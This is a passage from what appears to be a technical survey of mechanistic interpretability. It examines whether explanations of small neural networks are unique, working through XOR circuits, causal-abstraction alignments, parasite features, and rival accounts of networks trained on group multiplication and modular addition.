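Two controls would separate these explanations. The first tests the search on data with a known law. Researchers would shuffle the network's prediction errors among the data points and add them to the true forces. The resulting data would follow Newton's law with errors as large as the network's, but without any pattern in them. In the second control, researchers would repeat the readout on the same pretrained network with different labels, different random starting points and frozen weights, and compare the predicted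 forces before fitting a formula.

| Explanation | Search on the planted law | Repeated readouts |
|---|---|---|
| No compact law | finds it | agree with each other, but no short formula fits them |
| Failed search | misses it | may agree |
| Readout not identifiable | finds it | disagree |

If the search finds Newton's law in the planted data but not in the network's predictions, those predictions must depart systematically from the law. To rule out another compact law, researchers would also need to plant other formulas of similar length.

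Vafa and colleagues' oracle, a partial version of the first control, shows that the library and the search were adequate when the predictions were accurate, but not that the search would work with errors as large as the transformer's. Internò and colleagues' comparison is a partial version of the second control, and its two readouts disagreed sharply. The best-supported explanation is therefore that the five formulas depend on the fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about what the network computes when it predicts orbits. Vafa and colleagues' more modest finding, that a network can predict orbits accurately and still learn forces badly from a few examples, does not depend on the formulas.

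## Counting the explanations of a small XOR network

If a network is small and its inputs are binary, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many meet the chosen criteria, instead of searching for just one. Méloux and colleagues did this for small MLPs that they trained to compute XOR (exclusive or). They tested whether the criteria that interpretability researchers already use on larger networks leave a single explanation, and found conflicting explanations at every stage.

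### Two routes to an explanation

Interpretability researchers tend to work in one of two orders. In the first, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour, then work out what it computes. In the second, "what-then-where", they start with an algorithm that could produce the behaviour, then look for the neurons that carry out each step.

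In the circuit-first approach, researchers run a circuit without the rest of the network and measure the circuit error, which is how far its outputs differ from the full network's. A perfect circuit has zero error, so for XOR it must give the same answer as the network on all four inputs.

The next step is to read the circuit as a set of logic gates. A mapping assigns a gate to each neuron and divides the neuron's values into "off" and "on". It is consistent if, on every input, each neuron is on exactly when its gate would be, given the states of the neurons that feed into it. Consider a made-up network with two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, whose output is on when h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.3:

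| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | off |

If both neurons count as on above 0.5, h₁ behaves like "a or b" and h₂ like "a and b", and the output is on when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. With cutoffs of 0.8 for h₁ and 0.1 for h₂, h₁ behaves like "a and b" and h₂ like "a or b". Both mappings are consistent on all four inputs, but they assign the gates to opposite neurons.

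On the algorithm-first route, researchers use interchange interventions, a form of patching that makes matching changes to the network and the algorithm. They choose a base input, a source input and one of the algorithm's variables. They run the algorithm on the base input, but give that variable the value it has on the source input. They also run the network on the base input, but give the neurons that supposedly carry the variable the activations they have on the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

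Suppose the base is (1, 1), the source is (0, 1), and we swap h₁. Its value drops from 0.9 to 0.7 while h₂ stays at 0.8, so the difference h₁ − h₂ is −0.1 and the output is off. Under the first mapping, h₁ carries "a or b", which is true of both inputs, so the algorithm also predicts "off". Under the second, h₁ carries "a and b", which changes from true to false, so the algorithm predicts "on". Swapping h₁ over all 16 pairs of base and source separates the two mappings, which observation could not do. The first has an accuracy of 100% and the second 38% (6 of 16).

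An imperfect score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose someone claimed that a neuron with no effect on the output carried "a and b". Swapping that variable changes the algorithm's answer in only 5 of the 16 pairs, so the claim would still score 69%.

### How many explanations passed

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one XOR network. Each had 535.8 consistent gate readings on average, or about 45,500 circuit-reading pairs in total. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they tested only two and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, meaning mappings with 100% interchange accuracy and no unnecessary neurons.

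Some of these counts are complete and others are lower bounds:

| Count | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits in one XOR network | 85 | complete for that network |
| Gate readings per circuit | 535.8 on average | complete for the gates in the candidate library |
| Perfect minimal mappings | 159 | lower bound, because other algorithms might also fit |
| Circuits in a network that classifies images of digits | 3,209 | lower bound, because the network has too many possible circuits to check |

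As the hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons, the median count rose from 38 to about 910,000 on the circuit-first route, and from 8 to about 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. This growth is unsurprising, because wider networks contain many more possible circuits. A network with two inputs, one output and two hidden layers of two neurons has 10 connections, and so 1,024 subsets of connections. Widening each hidden layer to five neurons raises the totals to 40 connections and about 1.1 trillion subsets.

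The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. But competing explanations remained, and neither longer training nor added noise removed them.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, looked for the conditions that make a circuit unique, also using small MLPs and Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers again produced many more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as penalties on weight size, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, although researchers often hope that sparse networks will be easier to explain. Task complexity was a much better predictor. Simpler tasks left networks with one causal pathway and more redundant circuits.

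### Which rivals conflict

The total of 45,500 overstates the disagreement. Some perfect circuits may be a smaller perfect circuit plus unnecessary connections, and some gate readings may differ only in their labels. For example, swapping "on" and "off" for one neuron turns "a and b" into "not both a and b", and a matching change to the next gate preserves the computation. But six hidden neurons allow at most 64 relabellings of a single reading, so an average of 535.8 readings in a circuit of that size would have to include some that differ in more than their labels.

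The 159 mappings are better evidence of conflict because none contains an unnecessary neuron, so no mapping is just another with extra neurons added. Any two must involve different algorithms or assign the same variable to different places, and Méloux and colleagues count both as conflicts.

With duplicate neurons, two locations can both get a perfect score. Suppose the network in the table has a second copy of each hidden neuron, and its output is on when the two copies of h₁ minus the two copies of h₂ exceed 0.6. Take the base (1, 1) and the source (0, 1), and swap only one copy of h₂. The sum becomes 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.8, so the output turns on, as the algorithm predicts. Swapping the other copy instead has the same effect. Each copy matches the algorithm on all 16 pairs, so two researchers could report different copies as the location of "a and b", each with 100% accuracy.

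*How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, a forum post, repeats the circuit search on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. It also finds several sets of neurons that give perfect circuits, and many of these sets are not subsets of one another. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections does not single out one explanation, because two circuits with the same number of connections are wired differently.

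The post then reports tests of the circuits on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10). In a network trained with noise, these tests did not clearly separate the two best candidates. In a network trained with almost no noise, one candidate did better on the noisy inputs and another did better on the distant ones. More varied inputs therefore revealed differences between the circuits but did not identify the right one.

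### Matching any algorithm to any network

All these mappings put a variable in particular neurons. Trained networks often spread a piece of information over a whole layer, so researchers usually allow the mapping to transform the layer's values first. They swap one of the transformed values, then reverse the transformation to recover ordinary neuron values. If some reversible transformation makes the network's output match the algorithm's after every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the transformation to produce this match.

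The added flexibility can create a match where none seems to exist. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example based on a test of abstract reasoning. A subject sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

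Now take a system that works differently. It computes D₁, which says whether the first pair matches, and D₂, which is already the final answer. It outputs D₂ and makes no use of D₁. The following transformation nevertheless aligns it with the natural algorithm:

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_1 = D_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose both pairs match, so all four quantities are 1, and a swap changes B₁ to 0 while leaving B₂ at 1. Reversing the transformation gives D₁ = 0 and also D₂ = 0, because B₂ = 1 requires D₂ to equal D₁. The output changes to "no", as the algorithm predicts. Every other interchange also matches the algorithm's prediction, so the accuracy is 100%. Yet D₁ has no effect on the output when the system runs normally. The output changed only because the transformation altered D₂ whenever the swap altered B₁.

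Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen almost everywhere. If researchers may use any reversible transformation of each layer, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same values.
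3. At every layer, there are internal values that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The two-neuron network in the table fails the second assumption, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden values. Large networks are more likely to satisfy it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely satisfy it before training, if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model's final layer limits which outputs the model can favour, but in practice models seem able to produce every output.

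The proof builds the transformation one layer at a time. Each layer still contains the whole input, so the transformation can calculate every variable of the algorithm from it, even if the network never does. The spare neuron records the earlier variables. For every combination of values that a swap might create, some internal state leads to the output that the algorithm predicts. The transformation acts as a lookup table that sends each combination to such a state.

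The theorem covers only interventions that use values arising from real inputs, the kind researchers normally perform. It does not cover algorithms that give wrong answers to the task. It also proves only that a suitable transformation exists, not that anyone could find it.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such transformations with reversible neural networks. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and a task in which a sentence names two people and one gives something to the other. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names.

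Only the two larger models had learned the task, but the algorithm could be aligned with all of them. Alignment accuracy reached 100% at every model size even when the weights were random. For the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most complex transformation gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A network with random weights has not learned any algorithm, so the transformation must have supplied the algorithm.

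*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a failure of this kind, in which a brain-imaging study's standard analysis found apparent responses in a dead fish. The paper recommends treating claims about how a network works as statistical inferences about causes. An untrained network is then a natural control, because if an explanation scores as well there as in the trained network, its score is not evidence that training produced the mechanism.

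Flexible transformations can also erase evidence about where a network encodes an algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer MLP on a version of the matching-pairs task and compared rotations with more complex transformations. With rotations, the natural algorithm's accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that its variables were in the earlier layers. With the more complex transformations, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the conclusion about location depended on the class of transformations.

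However, the learned transformations had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. A transformation that works only for names from the training sentences is unlikely to describe how the network handles names in general.

### Restricting the transformations

The obvious response is to allow only simple transformations. Many researchers use linear ones, such as rotations, because they expect networks to store information along directions in the space of a layer's values. The theorem does not apply to this restricted class. In the largest Pythia model, linear transformations gave nearly perfect scores only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own progress on the task.

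Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the preference. Linear transformations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. A linear restriction would also miss information that a network stores in another form. They recommend the restriction only where researchers have reason to expect linear storage. Elsewhere, researchers must balance a transformation's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no agreed rule for how much complexity is too much. Researchers face the same problem when they search for formulas in noisy data.

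Geiger and colleagues justify the restriction differently. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some transformation aligns with it, because the transformation gives real control over the network's output. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. People usually want an explanation to predict how a system will behave on new inputs or after further training, and a contrived transformation gives no reason to expect it to keep working. On this view, linear transformations are justified to the extent that they help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear transformations helped predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

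This is the most useful reply to the theorem, because it replaces a preference for simplicity with something researchers can test. The failure on new names fits it well. But Geiger and colleagues understate the practical problem when they write that reversible neural networks could not learn the transformations. That was true of one algorithm, which copies the first object before comparing anything and stayed near 50%, but the same kind of network found nearly perfect transformations for several others.

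Linear transformations can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model. The neuron registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

To see how a transformation could link them, let the gender neuron g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let the number direction n be −0.5 for a singular subject, with positive values producing "are". Rotating by 45° gives new coordinates proportional to g + n and g − n:

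| | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | is |
| Base after swapping in the source's g + n | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The two sentences differ only in gender, but the swap changes the verb from singular to plural. The model cannot use the gender neuron, but this result could easily lead someone to conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number.

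The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. They trained linear transformations only slightly more flexible than rotations and found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, and they admit that this requirement is hard to state precisely. Other researchers have replied to similar examples that using otherwise idle directions does not make an intervention inherently wrong. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to control the output, but not if it is to learn how the model normally produces verbs.

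### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only needs to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, whereas someone who wants to understand it does. They also raise the possibility that some networks will always have several valid explanations, as some scientific subjects have several valid theories.

The pragmatic answer works well in simple cases. All 85 perfect circuits predict the XOR network's answers on its four inputs, so anyone who needs only those answers can use whichever circuit is most convenient. In the network with duplicate neurons, swapping either copy of h₂ controls the output. But the choice of circuit matters for predictions on unusual inputs, where the circuits in the forum post disagreed. Ablating the part named in an explanation can also fail to control the output, because a duplicate can take over.

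Anyone who finds the pragmatic answer too weak can demand stricter causal tests. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, from the same series of forum posts, ran four on the small XOR network. One tested whether the circuit's values could restore the right answer in a run on another input, and another tested whether replacing those values would spoil a correct run. Several circuits passed both perfectly. The other two applied the same checks to everything outside the circuit, since a circuit is incomplete if the rest of the network can restore the answer without it. These tests picked out a single set of neurons, but several ways of wiring those neurons together still had identical scores.

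The tests therefore support a claim about which neurons matter in that network, but not about which of their connections matter. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under intervention does not show where each variable is, unless the mapping also assigns each variable its own part of the network.

XOR networks may make the problem look worse than it is. A circuit has to match only four answers, and one that computed a random Boolean function of two inputs would do so one time in 16. A task with thousands of varied inputs would rule out far more circuits. Two findings support this objection. The count fell when networks learned several functions, and simpler tasks left more redundant circuits.

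*How Far Can Observation Take Us?* takes the opposite view, arguing that a tiny network with a known function is the easiest possible case, so a method that cannot find the right circuit there should not be trusted on a large model. That goes too far, since a richer task may supply evidence that XOR lacks. The small-network results do show that a perfect score on these criteria does not imply a unique explanation. They do not show how many competing explanations to expect in a large model, where harder tasks should reduce the number and extra neurons should increase it. Early tests on pretrained language models suggest that the problem persists. The interchangeable circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues came from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports circuits that perform well on the same task but have little structure in common.

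## Three accounts of networks trained on group multiplication

People, like search programs, can reach rival explanations of what a network computes. Three teams studied the same kind of small network trained on group multiplication, and each proposed a different algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that the network multiplies matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that it sorts its inputs into classes called cosets and counts matches. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more detailed algorithm that accounts for much of what the other two teams saw.

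### Multiplying permutations

A permutation x of five numbered places rearranges the items in them, moving the item in place k to place x(k). The product xy is the result of applying y first, then x. If y swaps places 1 and 2 and x swaps places 2 and 3, then xy moves the item in place 1 to place 3, whereas yx moves it to place 2.

The 120 permutations of five things form a group called S₅. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members into another member. One member changes nothing when combined with another, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave the thing in place 5 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed member of the group gives a coset. For example, carrying out each of those 24 permutations and then a fixed permutation that moves the thing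 in place 5 to place 1 gives the 24 permutations that move it there. The thing in place 5 has five possible destinations, so there are five cosets of this kind, and every permutation is in exactly one of them.

A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their product. For the hours on a clock, the matrix for k hours could be a rotation by 30k degrees. A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, and two matter most here. The sign representation is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The standard representation describes how permutations shuffle vectors with five coordinates that sum to zero. Shuffling keeps the sum at zero, and these vectors form a four-dimensional space, so the matrices are 4×4.

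The network receives two permutations, x and y, and scores all 120 possible answers z. Each neuron has one learned number for every x and another for every y. It adds the two and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The score for z is the sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight for z, plus a bias that depends only on z. There are only 14,400 input pairs, so researchers can check every one.

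### The sign circuit

All three teams agree that the networks multiply signs. Writing s for the sign, Wu and colleagues give a circuit of two neurons and a bias:

$$\text{score}(z) = s(z) - s(z)\,\text{ReLU}[s(x) - s(y)] - s(z)\,\text{ReLU}[s(y) - s(x)]$$

The score should equal s(x)s(y)s(z), and the four possible cases confirm that it does:

| s(x) | s(y) | First neuron | Second neuron | Score | s(x)s(y)s(z) |
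|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | s(z) | s(z) |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | s(z) − 2s(z) | −s(z) |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | s(z) − 2s(z) | −s(z) |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | s(z) | s(z) |

The sign of xy is s(x)s(y), so the 60 answers with the right sign score 1 and the other 60 score −1. The bias supplies the standalone s(z) term. Without it, all answers would score zero whenever x and y had the same sign.

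Wu and colleagues' full formula also allows a second pair of neurons, which compute ReLU[s(x) + s(y)] and ReLU[−s(x) − s(y)]. With output weights of s(z) and a bias of −s(z), this pair gives the same score as the first in all four cases. The first pair is active when the signs differ and the second when they match, so recording the neurons' values would distinguish the two pairs.

### Matrices or cosets

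The sign alone leaves 60 candidates. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network narrows them down by converting x and y to the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of an irreducible representation ρ and multiplying them to get ρ(xy). It then scores each answer z by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when z = xy.

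They examined one S₅ network in detail and offered four kinds of evidence:

- **Scores.** The traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores.
- **Weights.** The tables of input weights could have had rank 120 but had rank 17, matching the 16 entries of a standard matrix plus the sign.
- **Neurons.** The neurons' values contained the entries of ρ(xy), although these explained only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons devoted to the standard representation.
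- **Ablations.** Removing the standard part of ρ(xy) raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Giving all 120 answers equal probability would score only 4.79.

They did not explain how neurons that add two numbers and apply ReLU could multiply 4×4 matrices.

Stander and colleagues describe a simpler role for each neuron. Suppose a neuron tests whether xy moves place 5 to place 1. Permutation y moves 5 to some place i, and x moves some place j to 1, so xy moves 5 to 1 exactly when i = j. Let the neuron assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. It subtracts the value of i from the value of j, so the total is 0 when i = j. If j is 2 and i is 4, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4, so xy does not move 5 to 1, and the neuron's output weights lower the scores of permutations that move 5 to 1. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, but a second neuron with the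 signs reversed can cover those cases. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and together they identify the product.

On this account, a neuron's number for x depends only on which coset x belongs to. Stander and colleagues checked this in 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, the groups of permutations of five and six things. For each neuron, they looked for the subgroup whose cosets best explained its numbers. By their measure, more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within some subgroup's cosets than overall, and most of these barely varied within them. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

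They also argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits the coset account. The standard representation shows why. The trace of a matrix that shuffles five coordinates is the number of coordinates it leaves in place, and setting aside the sum subtracts 1. Therefore

$$\text{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1}) = (\text{number of places that } xy \text{ and } z \text{ move to the same destination}) - 1$$

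Each agreement means that xy and z share one of the 25 cosets, so counting shared cosets gives the same scores as multiplying the matrices, apart from a constant. The correct answer has five agreements and scores 4, while every wrong answer has at most three and scores at most 2. The scores therefore cannot distinguish the two algorithms. The low rank of the weights cannot distinguish them either, because a table that is constant on these cosets is a combination of the standard representation's entries and a constant.

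Other evidence favoured cosets. The matrix account does not predict that neurons should be constant on them. Neurons concentrated on the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups, the correlation was −0.2%, although such neurons often belong to the same representation. Stander and colleagues also searched the hidden layer for matrix multiplication and found it only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

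### Points that permutations shuffle

Wu and colleagues combined the other two accounts. They define a ρ-set as a set of points that the matrices of ρ permute. For the standard representation of S₄, the group of permutations of four things, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For S₅, they can be five equidistant points in four dimensions. They associate each neuron with a pair of points from a ρ-set.

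For the standard representation, this gives 25 neurons of the kind that Stander and colleagues described, but with three further requirements. All 25 use the same five place values, all 25 pairs are present with equal weight, and each neuron penalises precisely the answers in its coset, all by the same amount. These requirements make it possible to prove that the circuit works. If v is the list of place values, the neurons' contributions add up to

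$$\text{score}(z) = \text{constant} - \sum_{k=1}^{5} \text{ReLU}\left[v_{x^{-1}(z(k))} - v_{y(k)}\right]$$

For the correct answer, x⁻¹(z(k)) equals y(k), so all five penalties are zero. For a wrong answer, the penalties come from the differences between the same five values in two different orders. If the values are all different, at least one difference is positive, so the wrong answer scores lower. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the correct answer scores at least 2 higher than any wrong answer on every input pair.

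The coset account alone does not support this proof. Wu and colleagues point out that it requires a neuron's total to be zero when the product is in the coset but allows totals close to zero in other cases. It also requires the output weights to be lower inside the coset than outside but does not specify their values, and it leaves out the bias.

The accounts disagree more about how neurons work together than about individual neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have the ρ-set form if and only if they are constant on cosets and built from the entries of one irreducible representation. Both earlier teams had therefore described the weights correctly but incompletely.

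The ρ-set account also offers an explanation for a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues reported. Over 50 training runs, networks learned the standard representation more often than another representation of the same dimension. The smallest ρ-set has 5 points for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Wu and colleagues' networks had 128 neurons in total. This explanation came after the observation, so it is weaker evidence for the account than a successful prediction would be.

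He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain part of the structure mathematically in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They studied networks that square each neuron's total instead of applying ReLU and train on every input pair. They proved that, under an idealised form of training, each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate), and its weights take the simple rank-one form that Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem does not establish that the neurons' points form a ρ-set or that neurons share the same place values. It also does not predict which representations a given network will learn. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that researchers still discover this only after training.

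### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the coset and ρ-set accounts with compact proofs, a method introduced by Gross and colleagues. A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network with less computation than trying every input. The program that produces the guarantee, called a verifier, works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly.
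2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the correct answer beats the best wrong one.
3. It uses the differences between the two networks' weights to limit how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

Suppose the margin is 2 and the differences in weights could reduce it by at most 1.5. The real network's correct answer then wins by at least 0.5. If the differences could reduce the margin by 3, the verifier guarantees nothing for that input, even if the network is right. A false explanation makes the idealised network a poor match, which lowers the bound but cannot produce a false guarantee. An accuracy bound of 0% is vacuous because every network meets it.

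The ρ-set account saves time because the idealised margin is the same for every input pair, so the verifier needs to run the idealised network only once. For a network with m neurons and a group with |G| members, the number of operations grows in proportion to m|G|², compared with m|G|³ for trying every input. Wu and colleagues compared the methods on 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
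|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, the 55% of networks that fit it | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The ρ-set bounds were mostly near 100% or at 0%. The 55% of networks that fit the account had an average bound of 91.7%, which contributes 50.4 percentage points to the overall average, so the other networks contributed almost nothing. In some of those, the place values differed between neurons, and in others, some pairs of points were missing. The proof assumes that neither happens, which partly explains why the average is higher for networks that fit the account.

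All 100 networks had neurons that were constant on cosets and tied to a single representation. The observations behind both earlier accounts therefore held even in the 45 networks whose overall algorithm remains unexplained. The ρ-set account failed slightly more often on S₄, where 48% of networks did not fit it, and much more often on A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects, where 78% did not.

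A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation because the verifier checks the explanation against the network's weights as well as its answers. But the bound does not prove that the explanation is unique, since a different description of the same weights might produce an equally tight bound. The 0.75 seconds do not include the time needed to find the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran the automated part of that search several times for each network and kept the result with the best bound.

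A vacuous bound is much weaker evidence against an explanation. To build the coset verifier, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for everything the coset account leaves open, and they accept that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Even the ρ-set account gave no meaningful bounds on the networks' loss, as opposed to their accuracy.

### Interventions on a network without cosets

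Stander and colleagues had also tested their account by intervention. They swapped the numbers for x and y, reversed their signs, replaced ReLU with the absolute value, and added random noise to the neurons' totals. The results matched their predictions, and the researchers wrote that these experiments made them confident in their account.

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where totals wrap round to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks.

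| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100%, with lower loss | 99.88%, with lower loss |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect on both tasks. Stander and colleagues had considered the improvement with the absolute value especially telling because the matrix account did not predict it, but it follows from the fact that ReLU(t) equals half of t plus half of |t|. In a complete ρ-set circuit, the t terms cancel when the neurons' contributions are added, leaving only the |t| terms. Using |t| directly therefore doubles the circuit's scores, which lowers the loss of a network that is already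 nearly always right. Reversing both signs changes t to −t but does not change |t|, so the scores stay the same. The cancellation that explains both results does not require cosets.

An intervention can be strong evidence against an account that predicts the wrong result, but a correct prediction is only weak support if rival accounts predict the same thing. As with interchange intervention accuracy, a good result needs a baseline, which addition modulo 53 provided.

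### Clocks, pizzas and modular addition

Addition modulo n is also group multiplication, and it has produced a similar dispute. Trained networks typically place each number a on a circle at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/n, where f is a frequency, and they use several frequencies at once. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described two ways in which networks combine the points for a and b. A "clock" circuit adds the angles. A "pizza" circuit adds the points as vectors, or equivalently takes the point halfway between them. The table shows both for three sums modulo 12:

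| Sum | Angles | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 90° and 150° | 240° | 120°, 0.87 from the centre |
| 0 + 8 | 0° and 240° | 240° | 300°, 0.5 from the centre |
| 1 + 7 | 30° and 210° | 240° | at the centre |

The answer is 8 each time, and the clock always gives the angle for 8. The pizza's points lie along one line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza. For 1 + 7, the two vectors cancel, so this frequency gives no information about the answer and the network needs other frequencies.

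Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both of Zhong and colleagues' network designs form pizzas. They took a published network of each type and recorded the summed input to each neuron in the first layer after attention. For the frequency they examined in each network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as expected for a pizza, rather than forming the ring expected for a clock. They also compared 703 trained networks and found that neurons in the two designs were most active on very similar inputs. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

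Their theorem assumes that each first-layer neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, and this assumption alone rules out a clock in that layer. The recordings support the assumption, so the conclusion is well founded for the first layer. But rings appeared in later layers, so "clock" might still describe a later step.

The two descriptions can even apply to one calculation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that each neuron uses a single frequency with its own phase φ, a shift of the wave along the circle. The phases are spread evenly, and the phase of a neuron's output weights is 2φ. In a network that squares its neurons' totals, averaging over the phases leaves this contribution to the score of answer c:

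$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \cos(\theta_a - \theta_b)\right]\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

The last factor is largest when c = a + b, as in the clock algorithm. The factor in brackets depends on the difference between the inputs and is zero when they are opposite each other on the circle, as in the pizza algorithm. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term that peaks at a + b and two terms, half as large, that peak at 2a and 2b. With all frequencies combined, the score for 3 + 5 modulo 23 is highest at 8 and has peaks half as high at 6 and 10. He and colleagues call this a "flawed indicator" of the right answer.

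McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a more general account that covers clocks, pizzas and cosets in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder identifies a coset, and the two cosets share only that number. A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so they reorder the numbers around a circle by a fixed step and define a run of neighbours as an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer to such runs, and several frequencies together identify it. As they predicted, the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus n.

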